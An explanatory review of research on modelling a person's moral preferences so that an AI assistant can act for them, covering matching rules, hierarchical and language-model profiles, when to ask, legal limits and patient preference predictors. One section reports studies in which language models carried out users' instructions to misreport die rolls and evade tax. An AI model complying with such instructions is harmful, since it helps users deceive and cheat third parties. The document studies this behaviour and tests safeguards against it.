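Self-presentation is also a poor explanation of the mouse results. Students who made the real decision did so with the experimenter in the room, so they had at least as much reason to look good as those who answered a written question.

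Self-presentation probably plays a larger part when people can give the admirable answer for free but would lose real money by acting on it. In the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, feeling watched had no clear link with how much money people kept, but only 15 people were asked about feeling watched, and all of them had made the real decision. To measure self-presentation directly, researchers could ask some people the hypothetical question anonymously and others face to face, and then give both groups the real decision. If the anonymous answers were much closer than the face-to-face ones to what people did, Alice's profile should start with questions that she can answer in private.

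## How can answers about some situations predict choices in others?

Alice can answer only so many questions, and no list of scenarios will include every stranger who might stop the robot. Even a perfectly stable answer about one situation is of little use in a different one if the software can't tell whether the answer still applies. Designers can write a rule by hand for deciding this, estimate one from many people's answers, or leave the judgment to a language model.

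### Matching a new case to an old answer

Donati and colleagues wrote most of such a rule in the 2026 version of their model. The model represents a person's disposition as an entry that links a setting and the available actions to the action the person would choose:

$$(\text{setting}, \{\text{action}_1, \text{action}_2\}) \mapsto \text{chosen action}$$

The entry includes the rejected action because people sometimes choose differently when the alternatives change. Someone offered an apple, a peach and a pear might pick the apple, but pick the peach if there is no pear.

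A setting is a list of statements that are true or false. In the fruit scenario, the park is private, nobody is watching, there is a gate, the gate is open and there is something desirable inside. An action is described by four numbers from 1 to 5, which rate its consequences for others, its consequences for the person acting, its fit with social norms and its fit with personal experience. The designer of the questionnaire chooses these numbers. Grabbing a fruit is (1, 4, 1, 3) and not grabbing one is (5, 2, 5, 4).

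Suppose Aurora says that she would grab a fruit and rates her four reasons (1, 5, 1, 5). The software first checks whether her reasons resemble the designer's description of the action. One way to do this is the Jaccard–Ruzicka index, which adds up the smaller number in each pair and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

$$\frac{1 + 4 + 1 + 3}{1 + 5 + 1 + 5} = \frac{9}{12} = .75$$

Identical lists would score 1. Aurora's reasons scored at least .70, the threshold in this example, so the software accepts her answer and stores that she chooses (1, 4, 1, 3) in this setting when these two actions are available. If her reasons had scored below the threshold, it would have stored nothing.

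Now Aurora passes some fruit trees in a public park. Donati and colleagues describe grabbing a fruit there as (1, 4, 3, 3), because it conflicts less with social norms. They give no numbers for leaving the fruit, so this example assumes they are still (5, 2, 5, 4). No stored entry matches this case exactly, and Donati and colleagues deliberately leave open what the software should do next. It could do nothing, choose at random or use the entry with the closest setting. They suggest the Hamming distance as one way to measure closeness. It is the number of facts on which two settings differ. Here the distance is 1, because only the ownership of the park has changed.

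If the software uses the fruit entry and compares the actions with the same index as before, grabbing a fruit in the public park scores 9/11 (.82) when compared with Aurora's earlier choice, and leaving the fruit scores 7/18 (.39). The software therefore predicts that she will grab one. This is sensible, since someone who takes fruit from a private park will probably take it from a public one too.

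The prediction is less convincing for people who refused to grab the fruit. Suppose Alice left it mainly out of respect for the rules and rated her reasons (3, 2, 5, 4), while Bob was thinking of other people and gave (5, 2, 3, 4). Both score 14/16, or .88, against the designer's description of not grabbing, so the software accepts both sets of answers. It uses their ratings only for this check and then stores the designer's numbers for the chosen action, so Alice and Bob get identical entries despite their different reasons. In the public park it will predict that both leave the fruit, even though Alice's main reason is weaker there.

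The check also discards useful answers. Someone who leaves the fruit only because the owner might turn up could rate her reasons (1, 5, 1, 4). This scores 8/19, or .42, so the software discards her answer, even if she reliably acts on that fear. People with unusual reasons are among those who most need a personal profile. Designers can lower the threshold until every answer passes. Donati and colleagues also allow for descriptions of actions tailored to each user, but somebody would have to collect those descriptions.

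### What counts as similar?

The four numbers can fail to capture what makes two actions alike. Donati and colleagues describe helping the post office clerk as (5, 2, 4, 1), offering a place in a queue to someone in a wheelchair as (4, 4, 4, 5), and keeping the place as (4, 4, 2, 2). If the software knows only that Aurora would help the clerk, the index rates that action as .61 similar to offering her place and .60 similar to keeping it. Most people would see that helping the clerk and offering the place both involve helping a stranger. The numbers are only illustrations, and a designer might find better ones, but they show how much the predictions depend on the designer's choices.

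The list of facts has a similar problem, because the Hamming distance gives every fact the same weight. In another variant of the scenario, ripe fruit is also lying on the ground, which suggests that nobody is harvesting it. Donati and colleagues think this could change some people's answer from no to yes. The Hamming distance would give the fallen fruit the same weight as the presence of a passer-by, though one person may care only about waste and another only about being seen.

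The 2024 version of the model generalised much more broadly. Donati and colleagues sorted scenarios by which of the four reasons they tested, which gives 16 categories, and applied an answer from one scenario to every other scenario in its category. Someone who took the fruit and said the law hardly mattered to her would count as "law defying" in every scenario that tests only respect for the law, which is close to giving her a trait score based on a single question.

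Both versions assume that people act consistently in similar situations. When a helpful person behaves selfishly, the 2026 paper assumes that something interfered with the disposition. Like the philosophers' defence of character, this can explain any failure afterwards but doesn't help predict it. The stored entries also contain no probabilities, although people sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. Donati and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be this consistent, and suggest having a program learn the rule for new cases from stored dispositions instead of writing it by hand.

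### Learning what matters to each person

Statistical models can use people's answers to estimate how much each feature of a situation matters to them. The researchers who studied kidney patients did this to find out which choices were close. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the same method to answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars.

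They first break down the characters in each dilemma into features, so that an old man, for example, counts as both male and old. Each person has a weight for each feature. Adding up the weights of everyone who would survive gives the value, *u*, of each outcome, and the difference between the two values gives the probability that the person chooses to swerve:

$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{\text{swerve}} - u_{\text{stay}})}}$$

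For example, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) estimates a weight of 1.29 for a girl and .26 for an old man from the Moral Machine data. If swerving would save the girl and staying would save the old man, the difference in weights is 1.03. Based on these weights alone, the formula gives a probability of about 74% that a respondent saves the girl.

With these weights, the software can predict a choice between two groups of people even if nobody has been asked about that choice. The designer also no longer has to decide how similar two situations are, because the person's own answers determine how much each difference affects the prediction. If Alice's answers show that a stranger's age matters to her and clothing does not, the software will treat two strangers of the same age alike, whatever they wear.

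Models that use the same weights for everyone already predict quite well. Those in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* got about 76% of the Moral Machine choices right, and cutting the features from 1,562 to 181 did not change their accuracy. A personal profile is worthwhile only if it predicts more accurately than these models.

Prediction is difficult because each person gives few answers. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.25 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 per person. One simple way to build a profile from so few answers is to count how often a person's choices follow various moral principles. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* did this for 51,122 respondents who had completed all 13 dilemmas in a session. Such counts are rough. If someone follows a principle half the time and all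 13 dilemmas involve it, the count will fall between four and nine in about nine sessions out of ten. Many principles come up in only some of the dilemmas, which makes the estimates rougher.

### Borrowing from other people

Kim and colleagues reduce this problem with a hierarchical model, which treats each person as a member of a group whose weights vary around an average. When the software has few answers from someone, it assumes that the person is fairly typical. As answers accumulate, it relies on them more. For a single weight, the calculation is roughly:

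$$\text{estimate} = \text{group average} + k \times (\text{own answers} - \text{group average})$$

$$k = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance}}$$

Suppose the average weight people give to a stranger's old age is 1.0, but Alice's first eight answers suggest 3.0. If the variance between people is .20 and the error variance of an estimate from eight answers is .60, then *k* is .25 and the software puts her weight at 1.5. With eighty answers, the error variance would fall to about .06, *k* would rise to .77 and the estimate would be about 2.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

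The model also uses links between weights. People who care a lot about saving babies probably care about saving pregnant women too, so an answer about one helps predict an answer about the other. This could help with a problem that simple averaging doesn't solve, because a few well-chosen questions can provide information about many situations.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 Moral Machine users and drew samples of 4 to 128 people from them. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. It did better than two models that gave everyone the same weights and a third that treated each person separately, so using both the person's own answers and the group's improved its predictions.

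The model's probabilities also indicate when its predictions are uncertain. In a separate analysis of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to decide dilemmas in which the model put their chance of swerving near 50%, just as people answered difficult kidney questions more slowly. In such cases, a robot could ask Alice instead of guessing.

The conditions favoured prediction, though, because participants answered all 13 dilemmas in one session, the dilemmas all had the same format, and nothing was at stake.

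### When other people's answers mislead

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) gives a clearer idea of how much a person's own answers help predict their judgments. The researchers trained small neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, on either 30 answers from one participant or the pooled answers of all participants. They then tested how well the networks predicted each person's judgments in two tasks.

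One task used Moral Machine dilemmas. The other was to judge whether a computer-controlled character behaved respectfully in a simulated orchard, where several characters, each with its own plot, picked apples and collected garbage.

| Task | Trained on the person's own answers | Trained on everyone's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, described by features (9 people) | 79% | 77% |
| Moral Machine, shown as images (9 people) | 67% | 77% |
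| Respect in the orchard (21 people) | 59% | 48% |

The orchard figures are balanced accuracies, which average the shares of "respectful" and "not respectful" cases predicted correctly. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, however common that answer was. The pooled network therefore did no better than guessing, even with 630 training examples.

In the Moral Machine task, people agreed with each other more, so pooling their answers did little harm. With only nine participants, the difference between 79% and 77% could easily be due to chance. When the network's input was images, one person's 30 answers were too few to train it well, and the pooled answers were much more useful.

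In the orchard scenario, participants meant different things by "respect". One person considered only whether the character stayed on its own plot, while three others used seven criteria each. The group used twelve criteria in total, and only two participants used the same set. Averaging their judgments combined several definitions into one that few participants held.

A hierarchical model should cope better than simple pooling, because a large variance between people raises *k* and makes the software rely more on the person's own answers. But it can only adjust the weights of features a designer has included. It also usually assumes that the effects of features add together, but some people in the orchard followed conditional rules, such as that entering another character's plot was acceptable if that character had entered theirs first.

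Neural networks can learn rules for predicting choices if they have enough examples. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared neural networks with a hierarchical model on simulated Moral Machine participants. The networks did better when the simulated participants did not choose the way the hierarchical model assumed. Because the participants were simulated, the comparison can't show how often that assumption is wrong for real people.

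### Talking instead of listing features

A language model can work with ordinary descriptions, so nobody has to decide in advance which features of a situation matter. If Alice mentions that she finds it hard to help strangers when her child is crying, the model can use this even if no designer thought to include it.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* also tested this. Participants spent about 16 minutes discussing four examples with a language model, which suggested what they might mean by respect and offered alternatives. The model then judged new cases on each person's behalf and got 68% right on the balanced measure. A version without the guided reflection got 59%, the same as the network trained on 30 of the person's own answers.

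Conversation was less useful for the Moral Machine, where the language model got 65% right after discussing six examples, compared with 79% for the network trained on 30 answers described by features. Talking seems to help most when people need to explain what they mean, while a simple list of weights can do better when the relevant features are already known.

The conversation also changed some participants' views. Several started with a simple idea of respect, such as staying on one's own plot, and revised it after seeing examples or the model's suggestions. This may lead to more considered answers, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the software learned a preference or helped to create one.

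### From a role-playing game to a written profile

In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, Gianluca De Ninno, Paola Inverardi and Francesca Belotti tried to learn about people by watching them make choices in a story. They recruited ten people aged 21 to 66, who played a game about digital privacy in two groups. The participants played themselves, and a researcher led them through eight scenes and an ending. In one scene, a concierge asks for help setting up an email account and choosing a safe password, and the players have to decide whether to spend time helping him.

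The game took about two hours in one group and under an hour and a half in the other. Players kept a diary of their decisions and reasons, the researcher took notes, and afterwards everyone discussed how the game compared with their own lives. The researchers organised this material into tables, gave it to ChatGPT, and asked it to act as an anthropologist and write a profile of each person. They told it to look at how people made decisions in context and not to reduce them to fixed traits.

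A few days later, the participants answered ten yes/no questions about new situations. For example, a flyer outside a café offers a 50% discount if you scan a QR code. Do you scan it? The researchers compared how well three setups predicted the answers:

| What the language model had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Tables about the participant | 51% |
| The same tables and an overview of the game | 68% |
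| The same tables, details of the game, and anthropological texts and instructions | 81% |

With ten people and ten questions, there were only 100 answers to predict, so the last setup's 13-point lead over the second is a difference of 13 answers. The 81% figure also lacks a baseline, because the researchers compared the three setups only with one another. They report neither how often the majority answer would have been right nor how well a trait questionnaire would have done. If people agreed as much on these questions as they did on the five EXOSOUL scenarios with known splits, always guessing the majority answer would have been right 87% of the time, more often than any of the three setups.

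The weakest setup is a poor baseline. It had detailed notes on each person but did no better than a coin flip, so the improvement to 81% may be partly due to the model understanding the game well enough to use the notes.

The game may also have made the answers easier to predict. Players spent an hour or two dealing with scams and learning about the risks of public Wi-Fi. If this made most of them more cautious, a model could do well by predicting caution for everyone. One participant shared her email address early in the game but later criticised her own decisions. The two better setups correctly predicted that she would not enter her credit card details on an unfamiliar website. Her answer may reflect her personal development, or almost anyone might have answered the same way after such a game.

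Swapping people's profiles would be a simple way to test how much the model relies on information about each individual. If it predicted each person's answers almost as well from somebody else's profile, it would be relying mostly on what people in general do.

The least successful reported case shows that people's descriptions of themselves can be unreliable. A former law enforcement officer claimed to be an expert and spoke confidently during the game, but left uncertain decisions to the group. Yet in the questionnaire, the officer chose to scan the QR code without checking where it came from. The best setup predicted only six of the ten answers correctly, the same as the setup without the anthropological material. De Ninno and colleagues conclude that a profile should cover how much people understand about a subject as well as what they value.

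They say they used the predictions to check whether the profiles reflected the participants' values, not to show that they could predict behaviour. The result is encouraging for a first test with ten people, but it doesn't show that a long game works better than a short questionnaire.

### What language models assume about people in general

When a language model has little information about Aurora, it has to base its predictions on its assumptions about people like her. These assumptions play the same role as the group average in a hierarchical model, so errors in them will affect predictions about individuals.

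Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 data sets, including the Moral Machine, to test how well 45 language models could predict the spread of answers in groups of people. A perfect prediction scored 100, and assuming that every answer was equally common scored 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 41. Ten models scored below 0, which is worse than assuming an even split.

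The models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones generally scored higher, so current models may well do better. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, is a more lasting concern. It improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them on questions where people were divided, which is where a personal profile is most useful.

### Past answers, life stories and demographics

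Researchers have tried using several kinds of information to make a language model answer as a particular person would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews to simulate more than 1,000 real people. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), Wang, Ren and colleagues compared ways of presenting the same person's survey answers.

The researchers used answers from 480 people in 12 countries who had taken part in the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, migration, trust and ethics. For each person, they hid the answers in one of 13 areas and asked a language model to predict them from the other 12. In their own method, separate language-model "experts" first summarized the person's answers in each area. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the same range as the person's answer, even if it didn't match exactly.

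| Information given to the model | Correct in all 13 areas | Correct in ethical values |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten as separate statements | 52.1% | 63.7% |
| Original questions and answers (60 people) | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| A life story based on the answers (60 people) | 54.5% | 66.2% |
| Expert summaries | 57.4% | 67.3% |

The summaries did best overall, about five percentage points ahead of the separate statements. The comparisons with the original answers and the life stories are less reliable, because Wang and colleagues tested those methods on only 60 people. In ethical values, the area closest to moral choice, the summaries were less than one point ahead of the original answers. Elaborately rewriting a person's answers may therefore do little to improve predictions of their moral opinions.

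Wang and colleagues also report 91% accuracy on questions whose answers had gone into the summaries, which shows that the summaries preserved most of the information. Accuracy fell to 57% when the relevant answers were hidden, and this drop is a better measure of how hard it is to generalise from one subject to another.

Demographic details, such as age and education, helped mainly when direct evidence was missing. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 54.8% on the hidden areas, which the summaries did not cover, but by only about a quarter of a point on questions the summaries did cover. So if Alice has answered a question about elderly strangers, her age adds almost nothing to a prediction about similar questions, but it might help a little with a subject she has never been asked about.

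Predictions were also better in areas where people agreed more. The paper doesn't compare the results with the majority answer in each country, so it is unclear how much of the 57% came from information about the individual. The predictions were of survey opinions on subjects from economics to religion, not of what people would do in a particular situation.

### Would trait scores work as well?

None of these studies tested whether a language model predicts the same moral choices better from a person's trait scores or from their earlier answers. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) come closest to the subject in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, and argue that software should pay less attention to fixed traits. They collected 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user from different communities. A language model then filled in personality, values, motivation and risk questionnaires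 as if it were the author of each post.

Lasting differences between users accounted for only 26 to 28% of the variance in the resulting scores. Harry and colleagues attribute the other 72 to 74% to the user's state at the time of writing. For example, the same person may sound anxious when asking for help with a relationship and confident when discussing a hobby. At 26%, scores from two posts by the same user correlate at about .26, close to the .20 correlation between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests.

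However, the remaining variance also includes measurement error, probably a lot of it. The researchers scored each post twice, once using word lists and once using patterns found by a language model. For the same trait in the same posts, the two sets of scores correlated at only .06 on average. They reply that the two methods gave profiles of similar shape, with an average correlation of .71 across the 26 scales. But their formula for this uses the original scores, and some scales run from 1 to 5 while others run from 1 to 7 or from −1 to 7. Such differences could make almost any two profiles look alike.

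Harry and colleagues also gave three language models descriptions of users with six different psychological profiles and asked the models value-laden questions. The replies hardly differed between profiles. Adding a few trait scores to a model's instructions may therefore not be enough to personalise software, since the model may detect the description and still give everyone similar replies. But the models were replying to these users, not predicting their choices. A model that gives an anxious person and a confident one the same advice might still be able to predict that they would act differently.

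## What should a preference profile for an automated agent contain?

Today's assistants learn about their users without trait questionnaires. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) lists four ways products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this: remembering earlier conversations, following a standing instruction that the user wrote once, reading files in a project folder, and connecting to the user's email and calendar. A standing instruction in the free version of ChatGPT can have 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, which is enough for a few moral rules such as "offer my place in a queue to anyone in a wheelchair unless I'm late."

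Users have less control over what an assistant remembers. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) describes an AI agent's memory as storage that keeps facts, preferences and past actions across sessions. In March 2026, Google released a tool that imports such memories from other assistants. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) points out that software, not a person, had assembled the profile in Google's demonstration from asides in months of chats, so it partly reflected "what a system decided you meant."

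Memories also go out of date. Grush (2026) warns in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* that accumulated memories can make chatbots less useful. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that ChatGPT now updates its memories over time. But even an up-to-date memory of what Aurora once said doesn't show how likely she is to choose the same way again, which an agent needs to know before it acts for her.

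### Three designs for the same task

Suppose Aurora has an early appointment at a public office, and the booking system asks her assistant whether she would swap with a man in a wheelchair who has a later one.

The simplest profile is a trait label with default settings. Aurora spends about 15 minutes on a questionnaire, the software puts her in a group, and everyone in that group gets the same default, such as "swap". The assistant can then handle its first request without more questions. But it will give the same answer whether she has the morning free or a train to catch, however often she objects. Somebody also has to decide what a label such as "virtuous" implies about appointments, and a bad decision affects everyone with that label.

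Collecting a store of answers takes more of her time. EXOSOUL's thirteen scenarios took 26 minutes, and they cover only a small part of life. The assistant has good evidence if one of them matches the request, but otherwise it has none. Donati and colleagues suggest that it could then do nothing or choose at random. Doing nothing would leave the man with his later appointment, just as refusing the swap would. Choosing at random would be wrong half the time even for someone who always agrees to swap.

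Donati and colleagues also suggest reusing answers from cases with a different set of options. If Aurora once chose to swap when she could also have refused or passed the request to someone else, the assistant could assume she would still swap when she can't pass it on. This covers more cases, but it fails for people whose choice depends on which other options they have.

The last design starts with a general estimate and revises it after each answer. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early example, LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to be about a meeting. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, and it then kept learning from each user. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as relevant to scheduling.

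For Aurora, suppose people agree to 70% of such swaps, and the software gives this starting estimate as much weight as two of her own answers. (These numbers, and the costs below, are invented.) The estimated chance that she agrees is then

$$p = \frac{0.7 \times 2 + \text{times she agreed}}{2 + \text{times she answered}}$$

The estimate starts at 70%. It rises to 80% if she agrees the first time and falls to 47% if she refuses. Aurora doesn't have to fill in anything beforehand, but the assistant will interrupt her until it is confident enough. At first, it will also be least accurate for people who differ most from the average. It can also misinterpret her answers. If she refuses twice because she has a train to catch, the estimate will fall as though she disliked swapping.

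This is still the most useful design for an agent that acts often, because it can combine the other two. A trait score can adjust the starting estimate, and stored answers can then become the main basis for prediction. The design also produces a probability, which the agent can use to decide whether to ask.

### When should the agent ask?

An agent should act alone only if

$$\text{chance of error} \times \text{cost of error} < \text{cost of asking}$$

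If a mistake is ten times as bad for Aurora as a question, the assistant should swap without asking only when it is more than 90% confident that she would agree. At its starting estimate of 70%, swapping without asking would be, on average, three times as bad for her as a question, so it should ask. If she agrees five times in a row, the estimate reaches 91% and it can stop asking.

Someone who always refuses has to answer more questions. If wrongly keeping the appointment also carries a penalty of 10, it takes thirteen refusals in a row before the assistant's estimated probability of a no exceeds 90%. The assistant therefore interrupts people with unusual preferences more often, even when they are perfectly consistent.

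The two mistakes needn't be equally costly, though. Horvitz gave LookOut three options, which were to act, to ask or to do nothing, and let users adjust how good or bad each outcome was. Suppose that giving away Aurora's appointment against her wishes still costs 10, but failing to give it away when she would have agreed costs only 4:

| Option | Expected cost | Best when the chance that she agrees is |
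|---|---|---|
| Keep the appointment | 4*p* | Below 25% |
| Ask | 1 | Between 25% and 90% |
| Swap | 10(1 − *p*) | Above 90% |

Now four refusals are enough to stop the questions.

The 90% requirement is hard to meet for choices people disagree about. On the disputed kidney questions, even software that always predicted a person's usual answer would be right only about 86% of the time, so it would have to ask every time. A profile therefore reduces the number of questions mainly when mistakes do little harm or when a person is unusually consistent.

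Mistakes are less serious if the user can correct them. If Aurora could cancel the swap with a penalty of 2, the assistant would need only 50% confidence. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) takes later corrections into account. On household tasks, without relying on such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. However, a language model simulated the users, and real people may be less patient. Cancelling can also hurt someone else. The man in the wheelchair would lose an appointment he had just been given, and a penalty based only on Aurora's inconvenience would omit that harm.

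The simple rule assumes that an answer removes all doubt. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each possible question would improve the agent's decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for the effort of answering it. A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. In one test, the agent saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and could ask a question before predicting the next choice. Across all the tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers chose the size of the penalty, so the tests don't show how much an interruption bothers a real user.

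The burden of a question also depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. An agent that looks for missing information itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks. But an agent can also ask too little. In *LHAW* (2026), agents completed 64.9% of the steps researchers checked when they had a supervisor to ask, but 56% when told that the user was a busy executive, although each question they asked the executive helped more.

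### Should the agent copy its user?

Suppose Bob routinely breaks copyright and asks his assistant to get him a film for tonight. The most accurate prediction is that he would download a pirated copy. Donati and colleagues would not want the assistant to do the same, because they expect such systems to have built-in legal limits that no preference can override.

A legal limit rules out the pirated copy but leaves other choices open. A small film-maker might let viewers watch a film online and pay whatever they think is fair. Bob's record suggests that he would pay nothing. If the assistant asked him what it should do in such cases, he might tell it to pay €5.

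Donati and colleagues argue that software should respect individual preferences within the law, even when people's values conflict. They compare this to a free press, which is valuable whatever people publish. They also want to give users more power over digital systems that often give them no say, and a designer who served only people with approved values would take back some of that power.

Predictions of behaviour also have the advantage of being checkable. Researchers can observe whether Bob pays, but nobody can observe what he would endorse after careful reflection. A designer who claims to know this could easily attribute their own opinions to Bob.

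Donati and colleagues acknowledge that this approach depends on the quality of the law. If the law permits something cruel, the software will help people do it. Another objection is that other people bear the consequences. The film-maker never agreed to let Bob's habits determine the payment. Donati and colleagues also cite Iason Gabriel's point that people's desires can be biased or harmful, so a record of what users want doesn't settle what a system should do.

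The strongest objection, I think many users would agree, is that a habit may not reflect a preference at all.

Bob may pirate films only because paying is a nuisance. Once an assistant can pay for him in a second, copying his habit would repeat a choice he no longer has any reason to make.

A sensible compromise is to let Bob's explicit instructions override his habits and to ask him when the two conflict. His instructions might be more generous than his past behaviour, but the assistant will spend his money according to them, so they aren't hypothetical answers.

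People may accept legal limits on automated agents. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found across five studies that people rated AI more favourably than humans at upholding existing rules, because they suspected it less of ulterior motives. But it is easier to approve of an impartial rule-keeper than to accept your own assistant refusing, on legal grounds, to fetch a film.

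### How instructions change the choice

The way people give instructions can also change how honestly they behave. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 597 people took part in an experiment with ten die rolls. Each report earned between 1 and 6 cents, depending on the number reported, so participants could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, with one of three ways of instructing it:

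| Method | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Report the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Write a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Choose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and doesn't have to write out a lie such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". The dial also had five settings between the extremes, which made it easy to cheat a little, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

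This is a problem for any profile built from general settings. If Aurora tells her assistant to save her as much money as possible, it might understate her income on a form, which she would neither have done herself nor endorsed. A specific rule about forms would make this less likely, although a quarter of the people who wrote rules for the die rolls still cheated.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents complied about 25 to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money.

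These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The test of safeguards is more useful for designers, because it found that explicitly forbidding the misreporting of die rolls at the end of the user's instructions worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. This suggests that a profile's legal limits should name specific forbidden acts, but nobody can list them all in advance.

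### When the person can't answer

Doctors face a harder version of the problem when a patient can no longer say what she wants. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. When it isn't clear which treatment is medically best, relatives guess a patient's wishes only slightly better than chance.

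An earlier proposal was to survey the public and predict a patient's wishes from the wishes of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would ignore the patient's own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose training a language model on material from the patient herself, such as emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires about treatment.

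Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised model of a patient's preferences is unnecessary if her writings show what she wanted, because her family can read them. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people, yet its answer will appear to be hers. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. This tool is close to a store of answers, while the personalised model is closer to a general estimate revised by individual evidence.

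Marchegiani is right that a family should be able to see the evidence behind a prediction, but wrong to treat evidence as either sufficient or useless, since much of it is partly informative. A patient may never have said what she thinks about artificial feeding, but if she once refused a risky operation and often wrote that she hated depending on others, some preferences about feeding are more likely. The search tool would leave relatives to weigh these facts themselves, and people want a predictor in the first place because relatives guess poorly. A better tool would give both a probability and the evidence behind it.

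In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the proponents cite a prototype by other researchers that reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%, on par with or better than typical estimates for relatives. That is far below the 90% that Aurora's assistant needed. But the assistant can ask Aurora, whereas an unconscious patient can't answer, so a predictor for that patient only has to improve on the alternatives.

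Accurate predictions don't settle what doctors should do, either. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates what a patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others should follow that choice. Patients may also care how others reach the decision, for example whether their family takes part. Aurora may likewise want her assistant to ask her about some subjects even when it is 99% sure of her answer, and a profile should let her list those subjects.

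Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from two of their critics that a predictor could draft a patient's instructions while she is still well, for her to correct. An everyday assistant could similarly show Aurora its guesses about ten common situations before acting on any of them. She might overlook some mistakes, since people often accept recommended settings, but checking ten guesses would take less time than answering ten scenarios.

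### What to store, and the risk of storing it

A profile that helps an assistant predict Aurora's choices could also help other people judge or exploit her. Suppose an employer obtained applicants' Honesty-Humility scores and rejected those one standard deviation below average. In the cheating studies, about 62 of every 100 people with that score would have told the truth, so most of the rejections would be undeserved. Stored answers carry a different risk. A list of the films Bob has pirated is evidence against him, and a record of when Aurora gives way would show a dishonest seller which requests she finds hard to refuse.

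Earp and colleagues suggest asking for people's consent in advance and running the model on a local system, so that personal data doesn't have to go to another company. Local storage reduces the risk of a leak, but other systems can still observe what the assistant does. If Aurora's assistant always agrees to swap appointments, a booking system could learn to ask her before anyone else. She could limit this by capping how many requests the assistant accepts each month without checking with her.

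*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes an AI system with memory of its user as a system designed to read selected notes. For moral choices, those notes can be short. Each entry needs the situation, Aurora's choice and the date, and it should distinguish what she said from what she did and what the software guessed. The assistant also needs an estimate of how likely she is to choose the same way again, the harm a mistake would do to her and to others, and any subjects on which she always wants to be asked. Her explicit instructions and the legal limits belong in separate lists, so that records of her bad habits can't overwrite them. If a trait questionnaire supplied the starting estimate, the software can delete the scores once it has enough of her own answers.
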